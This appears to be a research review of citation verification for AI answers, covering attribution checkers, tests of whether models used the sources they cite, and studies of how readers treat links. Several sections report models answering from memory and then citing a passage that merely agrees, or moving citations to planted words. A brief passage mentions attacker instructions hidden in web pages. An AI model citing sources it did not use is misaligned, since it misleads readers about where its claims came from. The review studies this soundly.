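None of the eight scorers exceeded 0.62 on ExpertQA, and three more that Ding and colleagues tried did no better. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) built *ExpertQA* by asking specialists in 32 fields to write questions from their own work and then judge the answers. Specialists can use their professional knowledge to fill gaps in a passage, but a checker limited to the passage should not fill them. Annotators may also see more of the source than the checker does. Across all the datasets they examined, Li and colleagues attribute 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors to differences between the extract the model received and the text the annotators could see, which was often the whole page.

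Some human labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 datasets and looked for cases where a language model disagreed with the human label and gave plausible reasons. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 cases and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous claims and 68 errors by the models. Of the 100 claims from ExpertQA, 14 were ambiguous, and at least 7 labelled "not attributable" did have support.

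Bad labels probably don't explain all of the weakness on ExpertQA, because Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.731 there, though on only 102 claims.

Ambiguity often arises because readers know different things, as in Rashkin and colleagues' example of a film trilogy. Similarly, a match report about "United" supports a claim about the "Red Devils" only for a reader who knows Manchester United's nickname.

In Seo and colleagues' collection, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous. A perfect checker would therefore match the original labels between 84% and 93% of the time, depending on how annotators labelled the ambiguous claims. To score higher, a checker would have to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The error and ambiguity rates apply only to this filtered sample, and they may be too low even there, because nobody reviewed claims on which the models and the labels agreed.

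Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims also changed the ranking of checkers. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, behind larger general models. The procedure may favour language models, since other language models flagged the labels that might be wrong.

People disagree most where a claim is neither clearly supported nor clearly irrelevant. Annotators for *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) agreed less on partial support and contradiction than on full support. When Metropolitansky and Larson collected labels to test VeriTrail, agreement fell to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. Some disagreements were errors and others were reasonable readings, so the researchers suggest recording how the annotators voted as well as a single label. A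 confident yes or no from a checker is a warning sign when annotators were evenly divided, even if it matches the recorded label.

### Verifiers that give reasons

A score alone does not help a reviewer find the error. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explain its verdicts. The model matches parts of the claim to parts of the source, reasons through them in steps, gives a verdict with a confidence level, and names the type of error. In one example, the claim is that 60% of participants "significantly improved", but the source says only that they "showed improvement". SEVA finds no match for "significantly" in the source, classifies the error as inflated scope, and suggests deleting the word.

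These are F1 scores on ClearFacts, the cleaned version of Seo and colleagues' collection:

| Checker | Output | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples | Reasoning and verdict | 88.7 |
| ClearCheck, 8 billion parameters | Verdict, with optional reasoning | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | Score only | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Structured explanation | 69.8 |
| SEVA, 3 billion parameters | Structured explanation | 69.0 |

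SEVA nearly matches GPT-4o mini but is well behind MiniCheck, a larger model trained on more data. SEVA's explanations scored 0.997 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well they matched claims to sources, yet about 30% of its verdicts were wrong. A reviewer should therefore use the explanations only as a guide to where to look.

SEVA also rejects too many supported claims. Yuan and colleagues trace this to their training rewards, which offered more ways to earn points for rejecting a claim than for accepting one. They then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter version by training it on new examples of its weakest error types. By the fourth round, its F1 had risen steadily by 14.9 points on HaluEval, a set of hallucinations written by language models, but had fallen by 12.4 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

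### Validating a checker where it will be used

Goo and colleagues measured their five checkers on 208 SciFact claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa NLI | 25% | 97% |

It would be natural to use these rates to interpret the 3% and 18% from the research answers. If *r* is the share of supported citations a checker accepts, *s* is the share of unsupported ones it flags, and *u* is the true share of unsupported citations, then the share it flags overall is:

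*f* = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

*f* must lie between 1 − *r* and *s*, whatever the value of *u*. At its SciFact error rates, DeBERTa would flag at least 75% of any set of citations, but it flagged no more than about 18% of those in the research answers. AttrScore would flag at least 10%, but it flagged as few as 3%. The SciFact error rates therefore cannot apply to these answers, perhaps because the answers stay closer to the wording of their sources.

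Individual flags are no more dependable. Across 300 sentences from the research answers, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from labelled examples. With *n* unsupported citations and a target of catching a share 1 − α of them, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position *k* as the threshold:

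*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, and the operator flags every citation that scores no higher than the ninetieth-lowest example. On average this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the examples.

A threshold calibrated on irrelevant passages from the same paper as the correct one caught 90% of those passages but only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims. Real miscitations are harder to detect because the cited passage is usually on the right subject.

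An operator therefore needs labelled examples from the material the checker will judge, including realistic mistakes. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) had a legal expert label a sample of citations from Chinese legal research reports, and the language-model judge's labels agreed with the expert's at a kappa of 0.82. That result justifies using the judge on similar reports, but not on medical ones.

Anyone who publishes a citation score should report with it:

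- the checker's name and version, with its prompt or threshold;
- how much of each source it received, and how software divided the text;
- the share of citations that received no verdict;
- both error rates on labelled examples from the same domain, and the number of examples;
- who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed;
- whether the same model, or a close relative, wrote the answers.

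The number of examples is easy to underestimate. Suppose a checker flags 12% of the 2,000 citations in a law firm's research memos. An auditor labels 200 of them at random and finds that 181 are supported, of which the checker accepted 172 (95%), and 19 are unsupported, of which it flagged 15 (79%). Solving the earlier equation for *u* gives the corrected share:

*u* = (*f* + *r* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1) = 0.07 / 0.74 ≈ 9.5%

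But 15 out of 19 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 54% to 94%. Even if the 95% figure is exact, the share of unsupported citations in the memos could be from 8% to 14%.

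## Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a perfect checker would measure only whether a source supports a claim. It could not detect a model that answered from parametric memory and then cited a page that happened to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves two passages, one naming Berlin as the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin". There are at least three ways it could have arrived at its citation:

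| Passage cited | Where the answer came from | Supports the claim? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | That passage | Yes | Yes |
| The capital | Parametric memory | Yes | No |
| The nightlife | Parametric memory | No | No |

The first two cases produce identical text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and the source. Researchers have to look inside the model, or change its input and see what happens to the output.

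### Removing one passage at a time

The most direct method is to leave out a passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. For a statement *y* and a passage *d*:

influence(*d*) = log P(*y* | all passages) − log P(*y* | all passages except *d*)

Software feeds the model its original answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token, so the model does not have to write a new answer.

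The method fails when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose a council notice and a newspaper article both give 3 May as the date Mill Bridge closed, and the model writes that date. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "3 May" | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.96 | None |
| Article only | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Notice only | 0.95 | 0.01 |
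| Neither | 0.01 | 4.56 |

The date clearly came from the passages, because the model almost never produces it when both are missing. Yet each passage gets an influence score of 0.01, as if the model had used neither. A date learned in training could get the same two scores, and only the last row would distinguish the two cases.

### Many random removals

Testing every combination of passages is impractical, since ten passages already have 1,024 combinations. A method from 2024 tests a random sample instead. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, divide the source text into sentences and proceed as follows:

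1. Software makes a set of prompts, often 32, and leaves each sentence out of each prompt with a probability of one half.
2. For every prompt, it calculates the probability *f* that the model would write the original statement.
3. It converts *f* to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present:

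log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the prompt and 0 if not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This makes 32 prompts enough for a long text if only a few sentences matter, which is usually the case. In tests on questions about Wikipedia articles, 95% of statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, the three highest scores among the 98 source sentences were 58.1, 33.9 and 3.06.

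ContextCite would handle the bridge example better than removing one passage at a time, because about a quarter of its prompts would omit both passages. If all four combinations of the two passages occurred equally often and LASSO applied no penalty, each passage would get a weight of about 3.9. The linear model would still fit badly, predicting a 75% chance of "3 May" with one passage present when the real figure is 95%.

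More repetition makes this worse. If ten passages contain the same fact, only one random prompt in 1,024 omits them all, so a set of 32 prompts has a 3% chance of including one that does. If the set doesn't include one, all ten passages again appear to have little influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated information can make the linear model fail, and suggest holding back a few prompts to test its predictions. With ten copies, though, the held-back prompts would probably all contain the fact too, so the test would not reveal the problem.

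A source can also influence a statement indirectly. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence because it follows from the first. The analysis also takes much more computation than writing the answer, about 32 times as much with 32 prompts, although the prompts can run in parallel and one set covers every statement in the answer.

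### Probabilities, gradients and attention

Another approach compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages. MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, does this for each token of the answer. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* with the passages in the prompt and *q*(*w*) is its probability without them, the shift at that point in the answer is:

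shift = sum over all *w* of *p*(*w*) × log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

The shift is zero when the passages make no difference. For tokens with a large shift, MIRAGE finds the alternative the model would have produced without the passages. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, to find the words that made the model more likely to produce the chosen token over the alternative. MIRAGE cites the documents containing those words.

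On a set of questions in five languages, MIRAGE's citations matched human labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an NLI model using machine translations. The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so this result is stronger evidence that the citations are good than that MIRAGE correctly measures a document's influence on the answer.

Attention is cheaper to read, because the model computes it anyway. As the model chooses each token, its attention heads distribute weight over the earlier text. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, add up this weight for each source, where a source may be a passage, an image, or one second of audio or video:

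score(*S*, *C*) = sum of *a*ₜ(*i*) over every token *t* in sentence *C* and every position *i* in source *S*

Here *a*ₜ(*i*) is the weight on position *i* when the model writes token *t*, averaged over the heads in the last third of the model's layers. Adding the weights matters for video because one second covers hundreds of positions and no single one stands out.

Attention shows where the model read from, which is weaker evidence than a change in its output, so Yan and colleagues tested their scores by hiding the highest-ranked sources. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this had 77% to 96% of the effect of hiding the sources ranked highest by removing one at a time, depending on the type of material. For documents in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the figure was about a quarter until they trained separate weights for that model's attention heads. Long passages also tend to receive more attention whether or not they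 have more effect on the output. An outside auditor can't use the method on a commercial model that exposes only its text.

### Planting words in another passage

All these methods estimate how much a source contributed to an answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues tested the citation itself. They took a passage that offered no evidence for the model's answer, added text from that answer to it, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the passage, they counted the citation as post-rationalised. They reported this for up to 57% of citations by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Cited but Unused* that the results ranged from 12% to 57%, and that the upper end came from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour.

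Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. Software copies four consecutive words from a sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and software checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

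In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

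In the main test the second share is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, which always picks the most probable token, writes its original answer again. The control matters more in a variant that plants words in a passage the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts as following the planted words, the model follows them 79% to 90% of the time. But it cites the passage 100% of the time without them, so planting the words made these citations less common. Without the control, planting would have appeared to make them more common.

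The researchers compared the base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table gives the effect of planting in the main test, as a percentage of cited sentences.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
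| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents showed a detectable improvement, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since their training never rewarded them for citing the right passage. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although their training had prepared them to run their own searches.

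Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but it does not quite establish their conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the correct article both times. They also suggest that a model that cites the passage with the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

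### Replacing a fact

Abbas and colleagues test where a model's answer came from. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false number, and on memory if it repeats the original.

After one such change, the passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967. This error shows that the model used its sources. After another change, the passages gave 1952 as the date of the film "Smokey and the Bandit". The model still gave the correct date, 1977, but cited three of the altered passages for it.

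Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims from memory on ASQA ranged from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share overall, 15.7%, almost twice the 8.2% of the similarly sized Qwen model. Larger models probably know more of the answers already, but the study tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

These rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

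| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an impossible date is using good judgement, and it might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. Abbas and colleagues therefore think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where claims come from.

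An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because it didn't replace the dates in the passages' titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, so a model that answered 2016 could have read the date in the title. Replacing dates in titles too, and excluding cases where the question revealed the date, reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answers took a form the researchers had not planned for. They contained the false date, the date learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as relying on the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

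In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

### Detecting claims from memory

Replacing facts requires a second answer to every question, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a way to identify claims from memory without one. They compared ten measures on the same claims, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

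| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when the passages are removed | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, averaged over the sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping particular passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages entail the claim, according to an NLI model | 0.51 |

The researchers ran ContextCite on only one model, where it scored 0.507. It was designed to measure how much a passage contributes to a claim, and a passage can contribute to a claim the model would have made without it.

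The NLI result is mainly evidence that these checkers miss changed numbers. The altered passages contradict every claim from memory, so a good checker should have detected that a passage with the date 1952 does not support 1977. Abbas and colleagues tried four NLI models, and none did much better than chance. They explain the result by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes any test of support. That argument does not explain this experiment, but it is sound for ordinary answers. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker could not separate the two kinds of claim, because both would have full support.

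The best measures have a different weakness. They detect what the model knows rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims. When the researchers altered the passages, it kept that number for only 29 of these claims and followed the passages for the other 191 (87%). For those 191 claims, the passages seem unnecessary in the removal test but determine the answer in the replacement test. When memory and a passage agree, either may be enough to produce the claim, just as either of the two passages about Mill Bridge was.

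Even a fairly good score may be of little practical use, because claims from memory are uncommon. Suppose a system flags claims that seem to come from memory. Let *p* be the share of flags that are correct, and let *c* be the cost of missing a claim from memory, measured in false alarms. The average benefit of a flag is:

*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *c*). When both errors count equally, more than half the flags must be correct. The best result for any model was 45%, so 100 flags would correct 45 misleading citations and cast doubt on 55 good ones. If a missed claim counts three times as much as a false alarm, the required share falls to 25%. Flagging then reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other models. A real system would also have to guess which number in an answer is doubtful,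 and this lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The base model's highest rate in the planting test (14.8%) and its highest in the replacement test (15.7%) measure different things, although the numbers are close.

| Study | Change to the passages | Result that counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Answer text planted where it has no support | The citation moves there | Up to 57% |
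| Khan and Bhuyan | Four words planted in an uncited passage | The citation for that sentence moves there | 2.9% to 14.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | A number replaced everywhere | The answer keeps the old number | 1.2% to 15.7% |

A model could take Ledger's name from the right article and still move its citation to the cartoon, which would count only in the planting test. It could also state a date from memory and cite the same passage every time, which would count only in the replacement test.

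Each study also leaves out many answers. Khan and Bhuyan discard any answer with a sentence that breaks the one-citation rule. Abbas and colleagues need answers with a number they can replace, which included about 70% of ASQA answers but only 16.5% of ELI5 answers. They also discard 19% to 24% of cases because the new answer contains neither the original number nor its replacement.

Both 2026 studies used small open models from older generations, so their rates should not be applied to current commercial assistants. An operator can still run either test on almost any model, because both require only altered passages and a second answer. Only the detection methods need access to the model's probabilities.

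### How one model decides to cite

These experiments treat the model as a closed box. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B when it decides whether to add a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After the answer, the model could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop, and the researchers measured how far the copied values changed its preference:

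score = (*patched* − *irrelevant*) / (*relevant* − *irrelevant*)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop in that run. If the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5, so the copied values restored half of the difference.

In one example, the model receives a question about the capital of Uganda and a document that names Kampala. Early in processing, it matches "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Many parts of its middle layers then contribute, and later layers determine the final choice. Copying the values at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences.

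The researchers could also control whether the model cited a source. Strengthening the parts that favour a citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Weakening the parts that a citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may be separate from the process that produces the answer. Matching names often works, because a document that mentions Uganda is more likely to name its capital than one that doesn't, but it works poorly when several passages mention the same country. Reliance on shallow cues is also consistent with Khan and Bhuyan's tests, in which planted words easily changed citations. But Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so their study cannot show that the two processes are separate. It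 also covers only one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

### Cited sources and influential sources

Yan and colleagues compared the sources a model cites with those that affect its answer. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite its evidence after each sentence, hid the cited sources, and measured how much less likely its response became. They then repeated the test, hiding the same number of sources that OmniTrace had chosen, and subtracted the effect of hiding random sources from both results. The remaining drop in likelihood was 3.1 times as large for OmniTrace's choices as for the cited sources on audio and 1.7 times as large on documents, with no difference on video.

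Some citations were unreliable. Of 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

The comparison is demanding because OmniTrace selects sources for their apparent influence, so a cited source can have less effect than those and still matter. Hiding cited sources did more damage on average than hiding random ones. For individual sentences about documents, it did almost as much damage as hiding the sources OmniTrace chose (0.349 against 0.376). Results varied between models, and in MiniCPM-o 4.5 the cited passages and video segments had more effect than the ones OmniTrace chose.

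Other passages may influence an answer without appearing among its citations. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, call this mismatch the citation-influence gap. Their example asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A 3-billion-parameter model received ten documents, correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time and scored the change in the output:

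influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. The program classed one of the cited documents as having low influence and seven of the uncited ones as influential.

This illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. The average influence score was 0.97, so removing almost any document changed nearly all of the answer's wording. Because the threshold for "influential" depends on the median score in each example, a document can score high and still count as having low influence. If the average covers all ten documents, even the "weak" cited one must have scored at least 0.65. The measure may mostly reflect how easily a small model rephrases its answer. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated citations on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run to save computation, so they do not report how common the gap is.

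### Whether use matters

Someone who only wants to confirm a claim needs a reliable source that supports it. The page about Berlin is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards, as a historian might look up a reference for a date they already remember. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution reflects this view, since it ignores how the system produced the statement.

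Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage that agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks "confirmatory power". This is too strong as a general statement, because the passage's content is the same whether or not it produced the claim. But they are right to worry about selection. If four retrieved passages give one date and the model cites a fifth with a different date because it matches its memory, the cited passage fully supports the claim, but the citation misrepresents the evidence. A reader could discover this by checking the other passages for contradictions, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

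Wallat and colleagues make a different case in the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). Legal and medical documents can be too complex for most readers to check, so readers may have to judge an answer by the reputation of its sources. That makes sense only if the model used them. But a model can rely on an excellent medical guideline and misread it, so readers who can't check the guideline themselves still need someone else to check that it supports the answer.

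Whether the model used a source matters more to people who have to act on the system or its sources. Someone tracing an error needs to find the passage that caused it. If the model misread a sentence, a search for text that supports its answer may find nothing, but ContextCite can identify the misread sentence. It can also expose instructions to the model that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

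Crediting authors also requires evidence of use. If a company paid publishers for each citation, it would reward pages that happened to match what the model had already written, and a page that shaped the answer without being cited would earn nothing. If it instead paid by influence, measured by removing one source at a time, two newspapers that reported the same fact could each receive almost nothing, as in the Mill Bridge example. None of these tests covers authors whose work reached the model only through its training data.

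An operator who withdraws a source needs to know which answers will change. Suppose a hospital removes a discredited treatment guideline from the documents its AI assistant searches. The assistant may still repeat the advice it learned in training and cite another page, so the hospital has to ask it the same questions again to see which answers changed.

When a source has been corrected, the replacement test is more informative than removing the source. The online shop's assistant wrote "30 days" even without the Returns Policy in its prompt, but that does not show what it would do with a corrected page. To find out, the shop can change the policy to 14 days and ask about the headphones again.

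## What readers do with the links

The shop can change its own page and ask the assistant again, but the customer has only the link. The link helps if the customer opens it and can judge what the page shows. People's reason for reading strongly affects how often they open links and how well they judge the pages.

### Readers with a question to answer

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested links under favourable conditions. Participants saw a doctor's notes beside GPT-4's summary of them. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the notes. A phrase with no basis in the notes either had no link or led to a related passage that might contradict it. GPT-4 added the links after writing the summary, and doctors who reviewed 159 of them found 129 completely correct.

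The researchers recruited 21 people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed the answers of the 20 who finished. The median age was 60. Each person answered eight questions about different notes, half with links and half without. Four of the summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4, and the questions about them required readers to notice that the summary didn't match the notes.

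On those four, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% (5 of 40) to 70% (28 of 40). On summaries that doctors had verified, the share rose from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, links cut the average time per answer from 2.5 minutes to 1.4. People without links were not significantly less confident, even though 35 of their 40 answers about the faulty summaries were wrong.

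The notes were only about 300 words long, and each question directed the reader to the relevant part. The experiment is good evidence that links help people who already have a reason to look.

### Researchers editing a draft

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to everyday work. In the study, 26 researchers at NASA edited two drafts written by Gemini, each about 300 words long. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. While editing, participants could question a chatbot about the papers.

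Participants had ordinary links from the chatbot's sentences to the source text for one draft and PaperTrail for the other. PaperTrail splits each answer into claims, matches them with claims in the papers, and shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which relevant claims from the papers the answer omits. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two interfaces had the same effect.

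| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

PaperTrail lowered trust but did not detectably change how much people edited. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but a p-value of 0.137 is too high to support that.

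Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints, and one reported depending on the AI more because of them.

The study's design may also have hidden an effect. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, but the researchers measured changes to a draft that had no annotations. They also counted how many words people changed, so correcting one important error would barely affect the count. They did not measure the accuracy of the final texts, so it is unclear whether the lower trust was deserved.

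Even these participants were probably more engaged than typical users, because the researchers had excluded another 12 people, some of whom had rushed through the tasks without using the tools.

### How often people open a citation

Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources of an AI answer. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked a source in the AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The kinds of question that trigger a summary may explain some of that gap, but the 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison.

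Later reports are less consistent. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,000 users that also found fewer clicks, this time for Google's conversational search. Google has since started giving website owners data on clicks from its AI features. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the rates owners have shared range from worse than ordinary search to better. But owners choose what to share, and a site's click rate doesn't show how often readers check an answer.

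Frequent users may open more sources. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) cites figures from the research company GWI showing that 50% of daily users of Google's AI summaries click sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. These percentages probably count people who click at least sometimes. If so, they are compatible with Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits.

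All these figures may overstate how often people check sources, because people also click to buy something or read more. The figures cover Google search, so the rates for research tools and workplace assistants could be quite different.

### Trust in a citation that nobody has opened

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people from the online research platform Prolific each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some groups received relevant web pages, and others received pages the software had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

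Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be due to chance. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random citations raised it by 0.126 points, 0.268 less than relevant ones.

The paper concludes that citations increase trust even when they are random, but it reports no direct test of the remaining 0.126 difference. The spread of the ratings suggests a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

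The way the experiment displayed citations supports the conclusion better. Participants saw only a bracketed number, such as "[1]", and had to point at it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other 90%, they could not tell a relevant citation from a random one, so any trust they gained from the number could not have depended on the source.

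This also makes the 0.268-point penalty hard to explain. If it came only from the roughly one answer in ten that people checked, those answers would have had to score nearly three points lower. But when people checked answers with random citations, those answers averaged 7.55, about half a point below cited answers in general. The penalty may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

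People who checked citations tended to give lower trust ratings. That could mean checking reduces trust, or that people check answers they already doubt. Trust didn't change significantly on the questions that followed a check, even when the citation was random.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Trust also matters to developers, who use people's preferences to rank and train models. If people favor answers with citations without reading the sources, a developer can raise a model's ranking by adding more citations, whether or not they support the answer.

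*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that general users tended to prefer AI search answers with more citations. Visitors to a public website compared two anonymous answers at a time and cast 12,652 votes. The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, where zero would mean no relationship.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared the claims with the cited pages. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims, 0.27 for irrelevant ones, and not significant for those that contradicted their claims. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were loosely related to the claim, so a quick look might not have shown that they didn't support it. These are correlations, and longer answers, which have room for more citations, also won more often.

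Researchers vote differently when they compare answers to scientific questions. In *SciArena* (2025), supporting citations were associated with winning votes (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant ones with losing them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons by 102 researchers in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer whose citations were spread over a range of sources one standard deviation wider was 1.8 points more likely to win. Both associations had the same direction in a separate set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs.

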